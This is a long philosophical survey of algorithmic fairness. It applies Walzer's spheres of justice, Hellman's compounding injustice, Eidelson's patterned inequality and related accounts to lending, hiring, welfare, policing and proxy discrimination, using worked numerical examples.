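A high risk score can be a good reason to offer someone housing but a bad reason to keep them in prison. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that no single rule can govern the distribution of everything people value, because a prison sentence, a job and a hospital bed are different kinds of thing, and people should get them for different reasons. If Walzer is right, no fairness measure suits every predictive model, and a developer should begin by asking what the model helps to distribute.

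### Social meanings and dominance

Walzer calls the things people distribute *goods*. They include money, education, welfare, public office and political power, but also love and divine grace. As Reiner (2025) explains in the introduction to *Walzer and Justice*, Walzer thinks people in a society create goods together and share an understanding of what each is for, and that this understanding determines who should get it. The same object can have several meanings, as bread can be food, the body of Christ or a way to welcome a guest.

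A good and its rule make up a *sphere of justice*. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, listed the rules Walzer finds in his own society. Medicine should go to people who need it, punishment and honours to those who deserve them, higher education to the talented, and jobs to whoever meets the employer's needs. Wealth may depend on skill and luck in the market. Desert is therefore the right standard for some goods and irrelevant to others.

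Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere. He objects most to *dominance*, which occurs when having one good brings people other goods that they should get only for other reasons. A rich woman may own more boats than her neighbours, but her money should not get her better medical care or a seat in government. Affection is a good reason to marry someone, but not to appoint them to public office. The general principle is that nobody should receive a good x merely because they have some other good y, without regard to what x means. A society that follows this principle has *complex equality*. Walzer contrasts it with *simple equality*, such as equal amounts of money for everyone, which would not last because people would soon use their money differently.

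Walzer thinks a society can be equal even when every sphere in it is unequal, provided that success in one sphere does not bring success in the others. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are at the top of each of three spheres: money, office and education. If success in one sphere is unrelated to success in the others, about 271 people will be at the top of at least one sphere, and about one person will be at the top of all three. If money buys the other two goods, the same 100 people will be at the top of all three. Walzer admits that advantages carry over between spheres in subtle ways, especially along lines of class and race, but his "democratic wager" is that the talents needed for different goods do not all belong to the same people.

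### Matching measures to goods

Binns applies this idea to algorithms, first noting that most people object to tests for voters but not for job applicants. Everyone might have an equal opportunity to take a voting test, but some would fail, and a citizen's vote should not depend on talent or effort. Voting therefore requires equal outcomes, and the proper target is that no eligible voter loses the vote. Even statistical parity is too weak, since a model could satisfy it while wrongly removing 2% of eligible voters of every race from the register.

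Binns suggests that equality of opportunity is enough for jobs, because most people think it fair to hire the best-qualified applicant. Binns puts insurance in the same economic sphere. That seems right for car insurance, but on Walzer's view health insurance belongs with medicine, so using a model to price it by predicted illness would mean charging people for their need.

In the harder case of airport security, Binns suggests that statistical parity may be required even if base rates differ, because searching one group more often damages social solidarity. Suppose one passenger in ten million in one group carries a bomb, and two in ten million in another. Nearly everyone searched in either group is harmless, so equal search rates and equal false positive rates are almost the same requirement. But a random search in the riskier group is twice as likely to find a bomb, so parity could still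 reduce safety somewhat. Binns's proposal depends on valuing passengers' equal standing as citizens enough to accept less safety.

If medical care should go to those who need it, people with the same need should have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. This is equal opportunity again, with need as the outcome. Statistical parity is unsuitable because one group may be sicker than another. But the result depends heavily on how the hospital measures need. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) describes a hospital that uses patients' past spending on treatment as its measure. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one spent 9,000 last year and the other could afford only 3,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly will put the richer patient first. The choice of training label has then allowed wealth to influence medical care and, as with the managers' ratings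 in the hiring example, an audit based on the same label cannot reveal the problem.

In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga turns Walzer's theory into questions about a system. What goods does it distribute, and what rules should determine who gets them? Which spheres do the distributors and recipients represent? If the system already exists, what rule does it actually follow? Wielinga's example is a model that flags recipients of unemployment benefit for fraud inspections. Benefits should go to people who need them, and wrongly withholding them is a serious harm. Wielinga concludes that the system should wrongly flag as few people as possible and that, among the standard measures, equal false positive rates fit best.

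Keeping errors few matters at least as much as equal error rates across groups, which a system could achieve by levelling down, that is, by making more errors about the group it had treated better. The harm an error does depends on what happens after the system flags a claimant. A false positive takes up the claimant's time and causes worry if payments continue during the inspection, but it may leave them unable to pay the rent if payments stop.

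| Good | Rule | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Equal citizenship | No eligible voter refused |
| Job | Qualification | Equal opportunity |
| Freedom from airport searches | Equal standing | Statistical parity |
| Medical care | Need | Equal chance of treatment for equal need |
| Unemployment benefit | Need | Few false fraud flags, at equal rates |

Wielinga's question about the recipients reveals a problem that none of these measures would detect. If a city runs its fraud model only in poor neighbourhoods, error rates there may be equal for every group, while people elsewhere face no checks.

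Wielinga also points out that Walzer's theory does not explain why racial discrimination is so much worse than hiring by shoe size. Unlike money and education, race and gender are not goods, so racial discrimination is not a case of one good dominating another. The theory still condemns it because race is not part of the rule for distributing jobs or benefits, but it would condemn hiring by shoe size for the same reason.

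### Fair predictions and just allocations

Kuppler and colleagues also think different goods call for different rules, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about fairness measures. They compared the standard measures with theories of equality, desert, need and priority for the worst off, and found little overlap. Like Heidari and colleagues, they connected the measures with equality of opportunity and luck egalitarianism, but found none that captured need or priority.

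Their main example is an employment agency that offers training to people it predicts will still be unemployed in six months. Suppose the agency has 650 places, and 400 of 1,000 women and 250 of 1,000 men will still be unemployed by then, partly because employers discriminate against women. With perfect predictions, the agency could train everyone who needs it and no one else. Statistical parity would give each group 325 places, so 75 women who need training would miss out and 75 men who don't need it would get it. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that the prediction should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, so that the agency can correct them when it allocates places.

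Kuppler and colleagues are also sceptical of equalized odds. Suppose the agency's predictions are right for 90% of the people who will find work and 60% of those who will not, with the same figures for men and women. These predictions satisfy equalized odds, but the people who need help are four times as likely to be misjudged. Kuppler and colleagues object that nobody deserves or needs a higher risk of error than anyone else. This is a good criticism of the example, but need can justify unequal risks in the other direction. If missing someone who needs training is worse than training someone who does not, the agency has reason to make fewer mistakes about people in need. Wielinga's argument about benefits uses the same kind of reasoning.

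*From fair predictions to just decisions?*, by the same researchers, treats fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of allocations. In one example, a university department predicts how influential researchers' publications will be. It could use the prediction to interview the top 10% of job applicants, on the ground that they deserve it, or to offer a support programme to the bottom 10% of its own staff, on the ground that they need it. The separation is useful because the same kind of prediction can serve either rule, and the prediction does not determine which rule is right.

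Kuppler and colleagues' standard for predictions is *error fairness*, which requires errors to be statistically independent of every feature of a person, whether or not the law protects it. An institution such as an employment agency may be the only source of the good it allocates. If its model were systematically wrong about left-handed people, they could not get that good elsewhere, and Kuppler and colleagues think they would have a legitimate complaint.

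Error fairness is much stricter than its proposed test, which uses a regression to measure how much of the variation in errors people's recorded features explain. One way to calculate an error is to subtract the actual outcome, 1 or 0, from the score. In the coin example used against equal error rates, ten people have coins labelled with a 0.6 chance of heads. The six who get heads each have an error of −0.4 and the four who get tails each have an error of 0.6, so the errors add up to zero. The same is true for every other label, so the regression would find nothing wrong. But the errors are not independent of the labels, as error fairness requires, because someone with a label of 0.75 can only have an error of −0.25 or 0.75. In practice, the test comes close to requiring calibration for every recorded group, which is a reasonable aim but does not give everyone the same risk of a mistake.

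Kuppler and colleagues give group measures little role once an institution has accurate predictions and a just rule. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives them a clearer role. An institution first chooses a rule, such as ensuring that everyone has enough, and then checks how far it falls short. Fairness concerns how those shortfalls are distributed between groups. If a housing programme leaves 5% of one group and 15% of another without adequate homes, it has failed people in both groups, but the difference may also indicate a structural injustice.

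### Information and power that cross spheres

Predictive models make dominance easier because they can use an advantage in one sphere as evidence about another. Suppose an employer's model marks down applicants with poor credit records. Trouble in the sphere of money can then lead to trouble in the sphere of work. Someone who fell behind on debts after an illness may fail to get a job, and without a job will find it harder to repay the debts.

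The employer could reply that credit records predict performance, so it is not rejecting anyone *merely* for lack of money. Walzer's principle does not rule out this reply, and Wielinga notes that spheres are only partly independent. Employers may consider education, for example, because it can be part of being qualified. But in a society where people with one advantage tend to have others, almost any advantage will predict success, so if correlation were enough, the principle would forbid very little. A better test is whether the record shows something the job requires. A history of fraud is relevant to a job handling clients' money, but an unpaid hospital bill is weak evidence of whether someone can drive a van.

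Information can also cross spheres harmlessly. A city that uses house prices to find homes with lead paint uses wealth as evidence of medical need, and this may direct help to poorer people. Using information from another sphere is more worrying when it imposes a burden. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes a European city's system for detecting welfare fraud that scored people on their mental health history, relationships and the languages they spoke. People may have disclosed these facts to get care or support, but the system treated the information as grounds for suspicion.

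Companies that build digital systems can also cross spheres. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) examines the software that Apple and Google released during the COVID-19 pandemic to help phones warn people who had been near an infected person. Many privacy experts praised it because it stored data on individual phones and did not record locations. Sharon worries that the companies turned a legitimate advantage in making technology into power over health and politics. Some public health officials preferred a central database, which could help them check whether a contact was medically significant, since Bluetooth signals can pass through walls that a virus cannot. The companies refused when French officials asked for changes to allow this, so elected governments had to accept the companies' design or do without it.

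Comparing groups of users could not reveal this form of dominance. It does not follow that technology companies should stay out of medicine, where their skills may be useful. According to a summary by the UvA Institute for Advanced Study (2022), Sharon treats spheres as a heuristic and a crossing between them as a "red flag" calling for closer investigation. In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, Sharon (2021) also argues that simply contrasting the market with everything else misses the variety of values that people in these partnerships appeal to.

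### One model, many decisions

A person can also lose every opportunity within a single sphere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a serious moral problem. It becomes one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because the same people may then be excluded everywhere. They call this *systemic exclusion*.

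Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of capable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given capable applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five. In both cases, capable applicants get two wrongful rejections on average and each employer has the same error rates, so an audit of one employer at a time would find no difference. Real employers' mistakes are never fully independent, since interviewers often share prejudices, but a shared model can make their mistakes identical.

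*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2024), by Shomik Jain, Vinith Suriyakumar, Creel and Ashia Wilson, proposes that no set of algorithms should severely limit people's access to opportunities. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of *bottlenecks*, narrow points that people must pass through to reach many different opportunities. Some bottlenecks are more legitimate than others. For example, requiring people to read for nearly every office job is easier to defend than requiring them to satisfy one company's personality test.

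Pluralism leads to more errors if the shared model is better than its rivals. Suppose a model shared by ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of capable applicants, while ten independent alternatives would each reject 20%. For capable people who apply to all ten employers, switching to the alternatives would double the average number of wrongful rejections from one to two, but almost nobody would be rejected everywhere. That seems better for applicants, who usually need only one job, but it would be worse for patients seeking a diagnosis, who need the first answer to be right. Using different models also doesn't keep the spheres separate, because all ten could penalize people for being poor. A welfare claimant usually has only one office to apply to, so an effective appeal would help more than a choice of algorithms.

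### Disputed meanings and mixed goods

Walzer's theory seems to require more agreement than most societies have. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, objects that it takes too little account of social diversity, gives no clear method for resolving conflicts and is relativist. Other critics add that shared meanings may result from domination. If a society generally understood senior jobs as men's work, a hiring model that rejected women would seem to follow that society's rule for allocating them.

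Reiner replies that Walzer does not identify the meaning of a good with majority opinion. Many Americans think medical care should be for sale, but Walzer argues that their commitment to health and long life supports distributing it by need. An opponent would have to show that Americans lack this commitment or that it is compatible with selling care. In the same way, a critic of the hiring model could appeal to the society's own belief in careers open to talent. This matters for machine learning because a model trained on past decisions learns what people did, including where they violated their own principles. But Reiner's reply works only if a society has better principles to appeal to, and it does not fully answer the charge of relativism. Wielinga avoids the problem by leaving open where the rules come from, so a hospital could adopt a rule of need for some other reason.

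Walzer says that when people continue to disagree about a good, justice requires institutions through which they can express and settle the disagreement. A software company that quietly chooses a fairness measure for a welfare office bypasses those institutions, even if its choice is sensible.

There is also some evidence that people's views vary less between domains than Walzer's theory might suggest. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause asked people to choose between models for predicting crime and models for predicting skin cancer. Statistical parity matched participants' choices best in both settings. This is some evidence against the view that medicine and punishment obviously call for different measures. But two scenarios are a small sample, and participants may have chosen the simplest measure without thinking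 about what the good is for. On Walzer's account, such a choice would be a starting point for argument.

Many decisions involve more than one rule. A university place rewards talent but also leads to good jobs, and a hospital with one kidney may consider both who is sickest and who would benefit most. In his reply to Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, Walzer accepted that some goods may have complex principles and that the boundaries around a good can change over time. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* lists several ways to combine principles, which can give different results. For example, if one patient scores 9 for need and 3 for expected benefit, and another scores 6 and 7, ranking by need alone favours the first patient, while adding the two scores favours the second.

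| Method | First patient | Second patient | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need first, benefit to break ties | 9 | 6 | First |
| Equal weights | 6 | 6.5 | Second |
| 70% need, 30% benefit | 7.2 | 6.3 | First |
| Compare each patient's lowest score | 3 | 6 | Second |

All four methods are consistent with the idea that medical care is for the sick, and none counts money or status. Walzer's theory can rule out a model that favours richer patients, but it leaves doctors, patients and the public to decide how to weigh need against benefit.

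## Accurate predictions in an unjust society

Although wealth is a bad reason to give someone a kidney, a bank has good reason to consider it when lending money, because a borrower with savings can keep paying after losing a job. Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply to a bank for loans. The bank's model has no information about race. It estimates a 90% chance of repayment for everyone with savings and a 60% chance for everyone else, and these estimates are accurate for white and Black applicants alike. The bank lends only to people with savings.

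| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With savings, approved | 700 | 400 |
| Without savings, refused | 300 | 600 |
| Would repay | 810 | 720 |
| Would repay but refused | 180 | 360 |

Suppose also that past discrimination in jobs and housing explains the whole difference in savings, so that without that discrimination 700 of the Black applicants would have had savings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to show that accurate data can still raise a problem of fairness. If one can judge an algorithm's fairness apart from history, as Hedden does, this model seems fair because its scores are calibrated within groups and the bank applies one threshold to everyone. The philosophers discussed in this section think the history matters, but they disagree about why.

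### How the inequality came about

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. *Telic* egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, while *deontic* egalitarians object to it only when people have produced it unjustly. Parfit imagined a world divided into two halves, one richer than the other, whose people don't know of each other. A telic egalitarian would think this inequality bad in at least one way, but a deontic egalitarian would see no injustice, because nobody has wronged anyone. The deontic view also avoids the levelling-down objection. If the bank refused 300 more white applicants, it would make its approval rates equal without righting any past wrong.

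On the deontic view, the table alone cannot show whether the approval rates are unjust. The table would look the same if the Black applicants had fewer savings only because more of them had just left school. Binns concludes that anyone assessing a model needs history and sociology as well as philosophy. In the COMPAS dispute, this means investigating why the base rates differ, though Binns accepts that knowing the reason may not determine which fairness measure to use.

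Binns also quotes Lippert-Rasmussen on racial profiling: "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act." If profiling Black Americans does help the police find criminals, the reason may be something the white majority does or fails to do. In that case, the majority cannot defend profiling just by citing the statistics, because it first has to justify its part in making them true.

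This argument is strongest against lenders that helped to create the facts they rely on. If a bank refused mortgages to Black families for decades, those families could not build up wealth by owning homes, and the bank can hardly treat their lack of wealth as something it had no part in. A bank that opened last year did none of this, so explaining why it should also hesitate to rely on that lack of wealth requires a principle about how to respond to other people's wrongs.

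### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) proposes such a principle. She first distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women, and better data would then help. It can also create real differences in skills, health or wealth, which the data record correctly and better data cannot remove.

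In Hellman's main example, a life insurer sets a price for Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die during the coming year, even if they have left their abusers, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse her, but its price adds a financial cost to the harm she has already suffered. According to Hellman, people or institutions compound an injustice when they do two things:

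- they take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating the victim in a certain way
- they make the harm of the injustice worse by doing so.

The reference to immediate effects extends the principle to people like Aliyah, whose underfunded school left her without the skills an employer wants. The employer rejects her for lacking those skills, whatever the cause. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, because it chose its criteria in a society with unequal schools. By the same reasoning, the bank compounds injustice when it refuses applicants whose lack of savings results from discrimination.

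The idea has a legal precedent in a 1969 case, which Hellman (2017) draws on in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. An American appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

Hellman's argument that compounding is wrong is short and relies heavily on intuition. Although the bank is not responsible for past discrimination, it is responsible for how it responds, and refusing the loan makes the harm worse. This gives the bank a reason not to refuse, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone can justifiably leave a violent partner who was once abused, even though leaving adds to the harm the partner suffered. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary price, and that the law may have to require all insurers to do this so that those who do don't lose customers. In hiring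 and lending, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard.

Replacing the suspect feature may achieve little. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because of its unequal effect and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Darnell, a Black applicant whom employers have discriminated against, may do badly on all three too. Low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination can harm health, and men with low salaries are less likely to be married. A model that searches thousands of features for a substitute may select ones that the same injustice has affected.

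The bank also cannot tell which applicants discrimination has harmed. Of the 600 Black applicants it refuses, 300 would have had savings without discrimination and 300 would not. Hellman replies that decision-makers have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice is weaker when compounding is less likely. That seems right, but the bank would have to consider race to estimate that likelihood, and its model was supposed to ignore race.

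Lippert-Rasmussen, in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), doubts that there is a duty not to compound injustice. He finds it more plausible that people have a duty not to worsen the position of those who are already unjustly badly off. The two duties usually overlap, but suppose the bank has too little money for all its applicants and refuses Darnell by lottery. The bank has not used the earlier injustice as a reason, so it has not compounded that injustice, but Darnell is just as badly off as if it had refused him for his low savings. The lottery still seems less objectionable, which gives Hellman's view some support. But that could be because a lottery gives Darnell the same chance as everyone else.

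### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees with Hellman that accuracy does not make the bank's policy harmless. But Eidelson is more concerned with the policy's effects on society than with how each applicant became poor. An inequality is *patterned* if it follows race, gender or another socially important identity. Eidelson argues that patterned inequality does more damage than an equal amount of inequality spread at random.

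Stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. If race correlates with skill, employers may use race as a shortcut for judging skill, and people who expect to be rejected then have less reason to acquire skills. Segregation makes this worse, because people whose friends and relatives are also poor have fewer contacts who can help them find work. Stigma also affects how the public responds to hardship. Eidelson contrasts the reaction to crack cocaine in Black communities with the more sympathetic reaction to opioids in white ones.

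Selecting people by accurate predictions tends to preserve the pattern. Even if the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would approve 81% of the white applicants and 72% of the Black applicants. Imperfect prediction makes the gap much larger, because many people who would repay do not look like safe borrowers. Black applicants are 47% of those who would repay but only 36% of those the bank approves.

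Hellman and Eidelson often object to the same refusals, but not always.

| Applicant refused for lack of savings | Compounds an injustice? | Adds to patterned inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, and underpaid because of discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Black, and lost savings in a failed business without being wronged | No | Yes |
| White, and poor because an employer withheld wages | Yes | No |

In the second case, Eidelson would see a reason to lend because the loan would help weaken the pattern, whatever the applicant's history. In the third, the applicant may need the money just as much, but the loan would not have that effect. The two accounts also differ over a racial inequality that came about innocently. Eidelson thinks the case for reducing it would be just as strong, since the harmful effects would be the same. Hellman's principle would not apply, although Hellman leaves open whether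 people also have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune.

Eidelson considers patterned inequality the more plausible basis for anti-discrimination law. It explains why the law can protect members of a group without investigating their lives, but it gives a refused applicant no personal complaint, because the objection concerns the effect on society. Hellman's account gives victims a complaint of their own, but often neither they nor the bank can show that an earlier injustice explains their finances. The two reasons are compatible, and Eidelson accepts that some discrimination wrongs individuals.

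Eidelson's argument also depends on whether an intervention works. Suppose the bank lent to all 600 Black applicants without savings. About 360 would repay and 240 would default. If each default harmed a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helped one, the policy would do more harm than good, and concern about patterned inequality would be a reason to keep the original rule. Hellman could probably agree, since refusing a loan that is likely to ruin someone does not clearly add to the harm of past discrimination.

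### Unequal accuracy and caution

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend *situated predictive justice*, the view that differences in a model's performance between groups can be unfair because of background injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably reducing accuracy for others. On this view, the same gap is more serious if the group suffers greater injustice or if injustice caused the gap.

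The bank's model has such a gap. The bank makes the wrong decision, either lending to someone who defaults or refusing someone who would repay, for about 25% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Suppose rent records would divide the people without savings into two halves, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 30% chance. If the bank also lent to the first half, its error rates would fall to 13% and 16%. On Lazar and Stone's view, a bank that could easily get these records but did not would be treating Black applicants unjustly. But perfect predictions would satisfy their principle, even though a gap in approval rates would remain.

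In *Proceed with Caution* (2022), Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach are more sceptical of relying on algorithms under structural injustice. A fair procedure treats relevantly similar people alike, and they argue that an algorithm cannot judge well enough who is relevantly similar. The bank's model gives the same score to someone who gambled away an inheritance and someone employers kept out of well-paid work. They conclude that officials should use their own judgment rather than accept scores uncritically, and should look for more information when they have reason to doubt a score.

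This advice is sensible if officials exercise judgment well, but they may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Albright in which judges who could override a tool's bail recommendations did so more often for Black defendants, by demanding cash bail when the tool had not recommended it. Asking applicants why they have no savings could also be as intrusive as the judgments Anderson objected to.

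### Evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One uses historical crime data to predict where crimes will happen. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers when a camera records a violent crime. If there is more violent crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more officers there and expose more innocent residents to police searches and violence, but the camera system seems less unfair.

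Loi and colleagues argue that the other theories do not explain this difference. Even if the two systems had equal false positive rates, the cameras would still seem fairer. Both systems can compound injustice, because segregation and poverty help explain where the crimes happen. Lazar and Stone's principle does not distinguish the systems either, since both operate in the same unjust society.

Their own test is whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Applying it involves identifying what makes the evidence informative, checking whether that is part of an injustice, and, if so, considering whether the evidence would still be informative without the injustice. Camera footage passes because a camera would record a crime just as well in a just society. Historical crime data fail if they are informative only because *redlining*,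 the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, led to segregation and poor schools, which in turn led to poverty and crime.

Some predictions would also hold in a just society. Crowded stations would still attract pickpockets, and several burglaries on one street in a week would still be a reason to watch that street.

Officials should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people, but such evidence can strengthen the case for helping them. A city could respond to its crime data with better street lighting or community mediation. If patients in unstable housing benefit less from a drug because they miss appointments, refusing them the drug would be hard to defend, and a hospital could offer them transport instead. By contrast, evidence that a drug works less well in people with diabetes passes the test even if injustice has made diabetes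 more common, because the biological effect would remain.

The diabetes case suggests that the bank's evidence passes the test, which is surprising because discrimination explains who has savings. Loi and colleagues think postcodes would probably stop predicting creditworthiness in a just society. Savings would probably still predict it, because they would help people to repay after losing a job. Hellman and Eidelson would both object to the refusals. Loi and colleagues can accept this, because they present the test as a filter that leaves room for other moral objections. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is just.

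Many cases will also be matters of degree. Loi and colleagues suggest that past convictions could well stop predicting crime in a just society. It seems more likely that they would still predict it, but less strongly, since some people would remain more impulsive than others. Suppose a conviction now raises a person's chance of offending from 20% to 60%, but would raise it only from 10% to 20% in a just society. Only part of the conviction's value as evidence then depends on injustice, and a test with only two results cannot show this.

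### Measures that preserve or transform inequality

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) used a similar idea to sort fairness measures. They call a measure *bias preserving* if a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Equalized odds and predictive parity are bias preserving, as Kasy's proof shows. Such measures treat existing social conditions as a neutral starting point. *Bias-transforming* measures, such as statistical parity, do not, and a perfect predictor can fail them.

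Wachter and her co-authors argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination, so institutions should have to justify using a bias-preserving measure when they know the starting point is unjust. Their argument usefully challenges the assumption that removing errors removes unfairness. But the label "bias-preserving" can mislead, because in Thomsen's example of tumour diagnosis, preserving the real difference between groups is the right aim. The label "bias-transforming" can mislead too, since statistical parity changes the bank's decisions but not necessarily anyone's circumstances. If the bank reached parity by lending to 300 randomly chosen Black applicants without savings, about 120 of them would default.

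### Judging the institution

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, concludes that the usual approach to algorithmic fairness is too narrow. Green calls it *formal* algorithmic fairness because it assesses a single decision in isolation. Even a perfect risk tool could lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has created conditions that make crime more likely. The tool would meet the standard measures of fairness, but courts would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others had imposed on them.

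Green's alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, starts with two questions: whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the formal measures may be enough. Otherwise, reformers should try to reduce the difference before the decision, for example through better schools and housing, or reduce the harm that follows from the decision, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail. They should consider whether an algorithm would help only after that. Several American states, for instance, use algorithms to clear criminal records faster.

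Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility results, but it is one only in a limited sense. The measures still conflict as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. But if a high score leads to help with housing instead of jail, the court's choice of which measure to give up matters much less.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes the broader criticism that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including its staff and the people it judges, and that a model's statistics reveal little about it. For example, an audit of Kentucky's risk tool alone would not have found that its introduction benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties changed their bail decisions more than judges in racially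 mixed urban areas.

Bias audits can also distract from whether a tool works. Journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, and one assessment system gave the candidate a much higher score. Equal scores for men and women would not make such a system a good way to choose employees. Narayanan suggests that employers use these tools partly to avoid admitting that their hiring processes are broken, which makes algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage".

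Some of the remaining questions are political. In 2016, an investigation found that the share of white residents whose areas had free same-day delivery from Amazon was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust but doubts that scholars can determine how much of the country's past injustice a company must remedy. He thinks the public should decide, and that people will resist a fairness measure they find politically unacceptable, however well it is defended.

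One reply is that agencies cannot wait for these debates to end. A court has to decide what to do with the defendants before it, and if it uses a model, someone has to choose the model and its threshold. Refusing to use one leaves the decision to judges, who may be less accurate or more biased. Narayanan's position allows for much of this. He accepts fairness measures as diagnostic tools, but not as constraints that a model must satisfy, and recommends that for now predictive tools support human decisions instead of replacing them.

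Studying the wider system can also help an agency choose. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short jail stays do grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a court should not use such a tool to select people for jail, whichever fairness measure it satisfies. The bank's choice is easier, because using rent records would reduce its mistakes about both groups and raise the approval rate for Black applicants from 40% to 70%. It therefore has good reason to start using them before anyone settles how much it owes for past discrimination.

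## What it means to be treated differently because of race or sex

The bank in the last example had no information about race, yet it refused 60% of its Black applicants and 30% of its white ones. Its managers could say that nobody lost a loan because of race. This defence relies on what computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*, the idea that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use a protected trait.

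The defence looks weaker when the feature has less to do with money. Suppose another lender decides by postcode alone, in a city with two postcodes, North and South. The table shows two versions of the city, which differ only in who repays.

| | White, North | White, South | Black, North | Black, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Repay, first version | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
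| Repay, second version | 86% | 86% | 74% | 74% |

People in the North repay more often in both versions, so the lender refuses everyone in the South. It turns away 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones without knowing anyone's race. A regulator could ban postcodes, but a model with enough data would use substitutes. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) separates this practical difficulty from what the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the *hard proxy problem*. That problem is to explain what makes a neutral feature a proxy for a protected trait, which the regulator needs to know before it can ban proxies.

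### Four accounts of a proxy

One answer is that a feature is a proxy if it correlates strongly with the trait. Postcode meets this test fairly easily, since 80% of the applicants in the South are Black and 80% of the Black applicants live there. But a correlation can be strong in one direction only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hiring algorithm that marked down graduates of American women's colleges such as Wellesley and Smith. Nearly all these graduates are women, but most women did not attend such colleges. The US Supreme Court considered a similar asymmetry in 1979. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifelong advantage in applying for state jobs, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because non-veterans included men as well as women.

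Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the trait. One can test this by comparing people of the same race. In the first version of the city, postcode still separates better borrowers from worse ones among Black applicants (90% against 70%), so it is not a proxy. In the second version, postcode adds nothing once the lender knows an applicant's race, so it is a proxy. In an example that Hellman takes from Prince and Schwarcz, the law forbids an insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's model uses customers' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because of the members' genes, so the ban would achieve little if the insurer could use membership instead.

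The word "solely" makes this test easy to escape. Hellman objects that real postcodes would not count as proxies for race in lending, because they also reflect income and wealth. Yet the lender refuses exactly the same people in both versions of the city.

In *Defining Disparate Treatment*, Hellman (2023) proposed and then criticised a historical account, under which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it correlates with the trait. On this account, postcode is a proxy in both versions if most Black applicants live in the South because of segregation. The Facebook group is not, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out in a just society too.

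Johnson (2025), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, argues that a proxy need not correlate with the group. A feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. Suppose a bank once drew a no-lending zone around a Black neighbourhood and still refuses loans there, although the residents are now as mixed as the rest of the city. The bank can no longer infer anything about race from the zone, but the zone would still be a proxy on Johnson's view. This view explains why the policy seems tainted. It is less clear that the bank now treats anyone worse because of race, since its refusals affect Black and white people equally.

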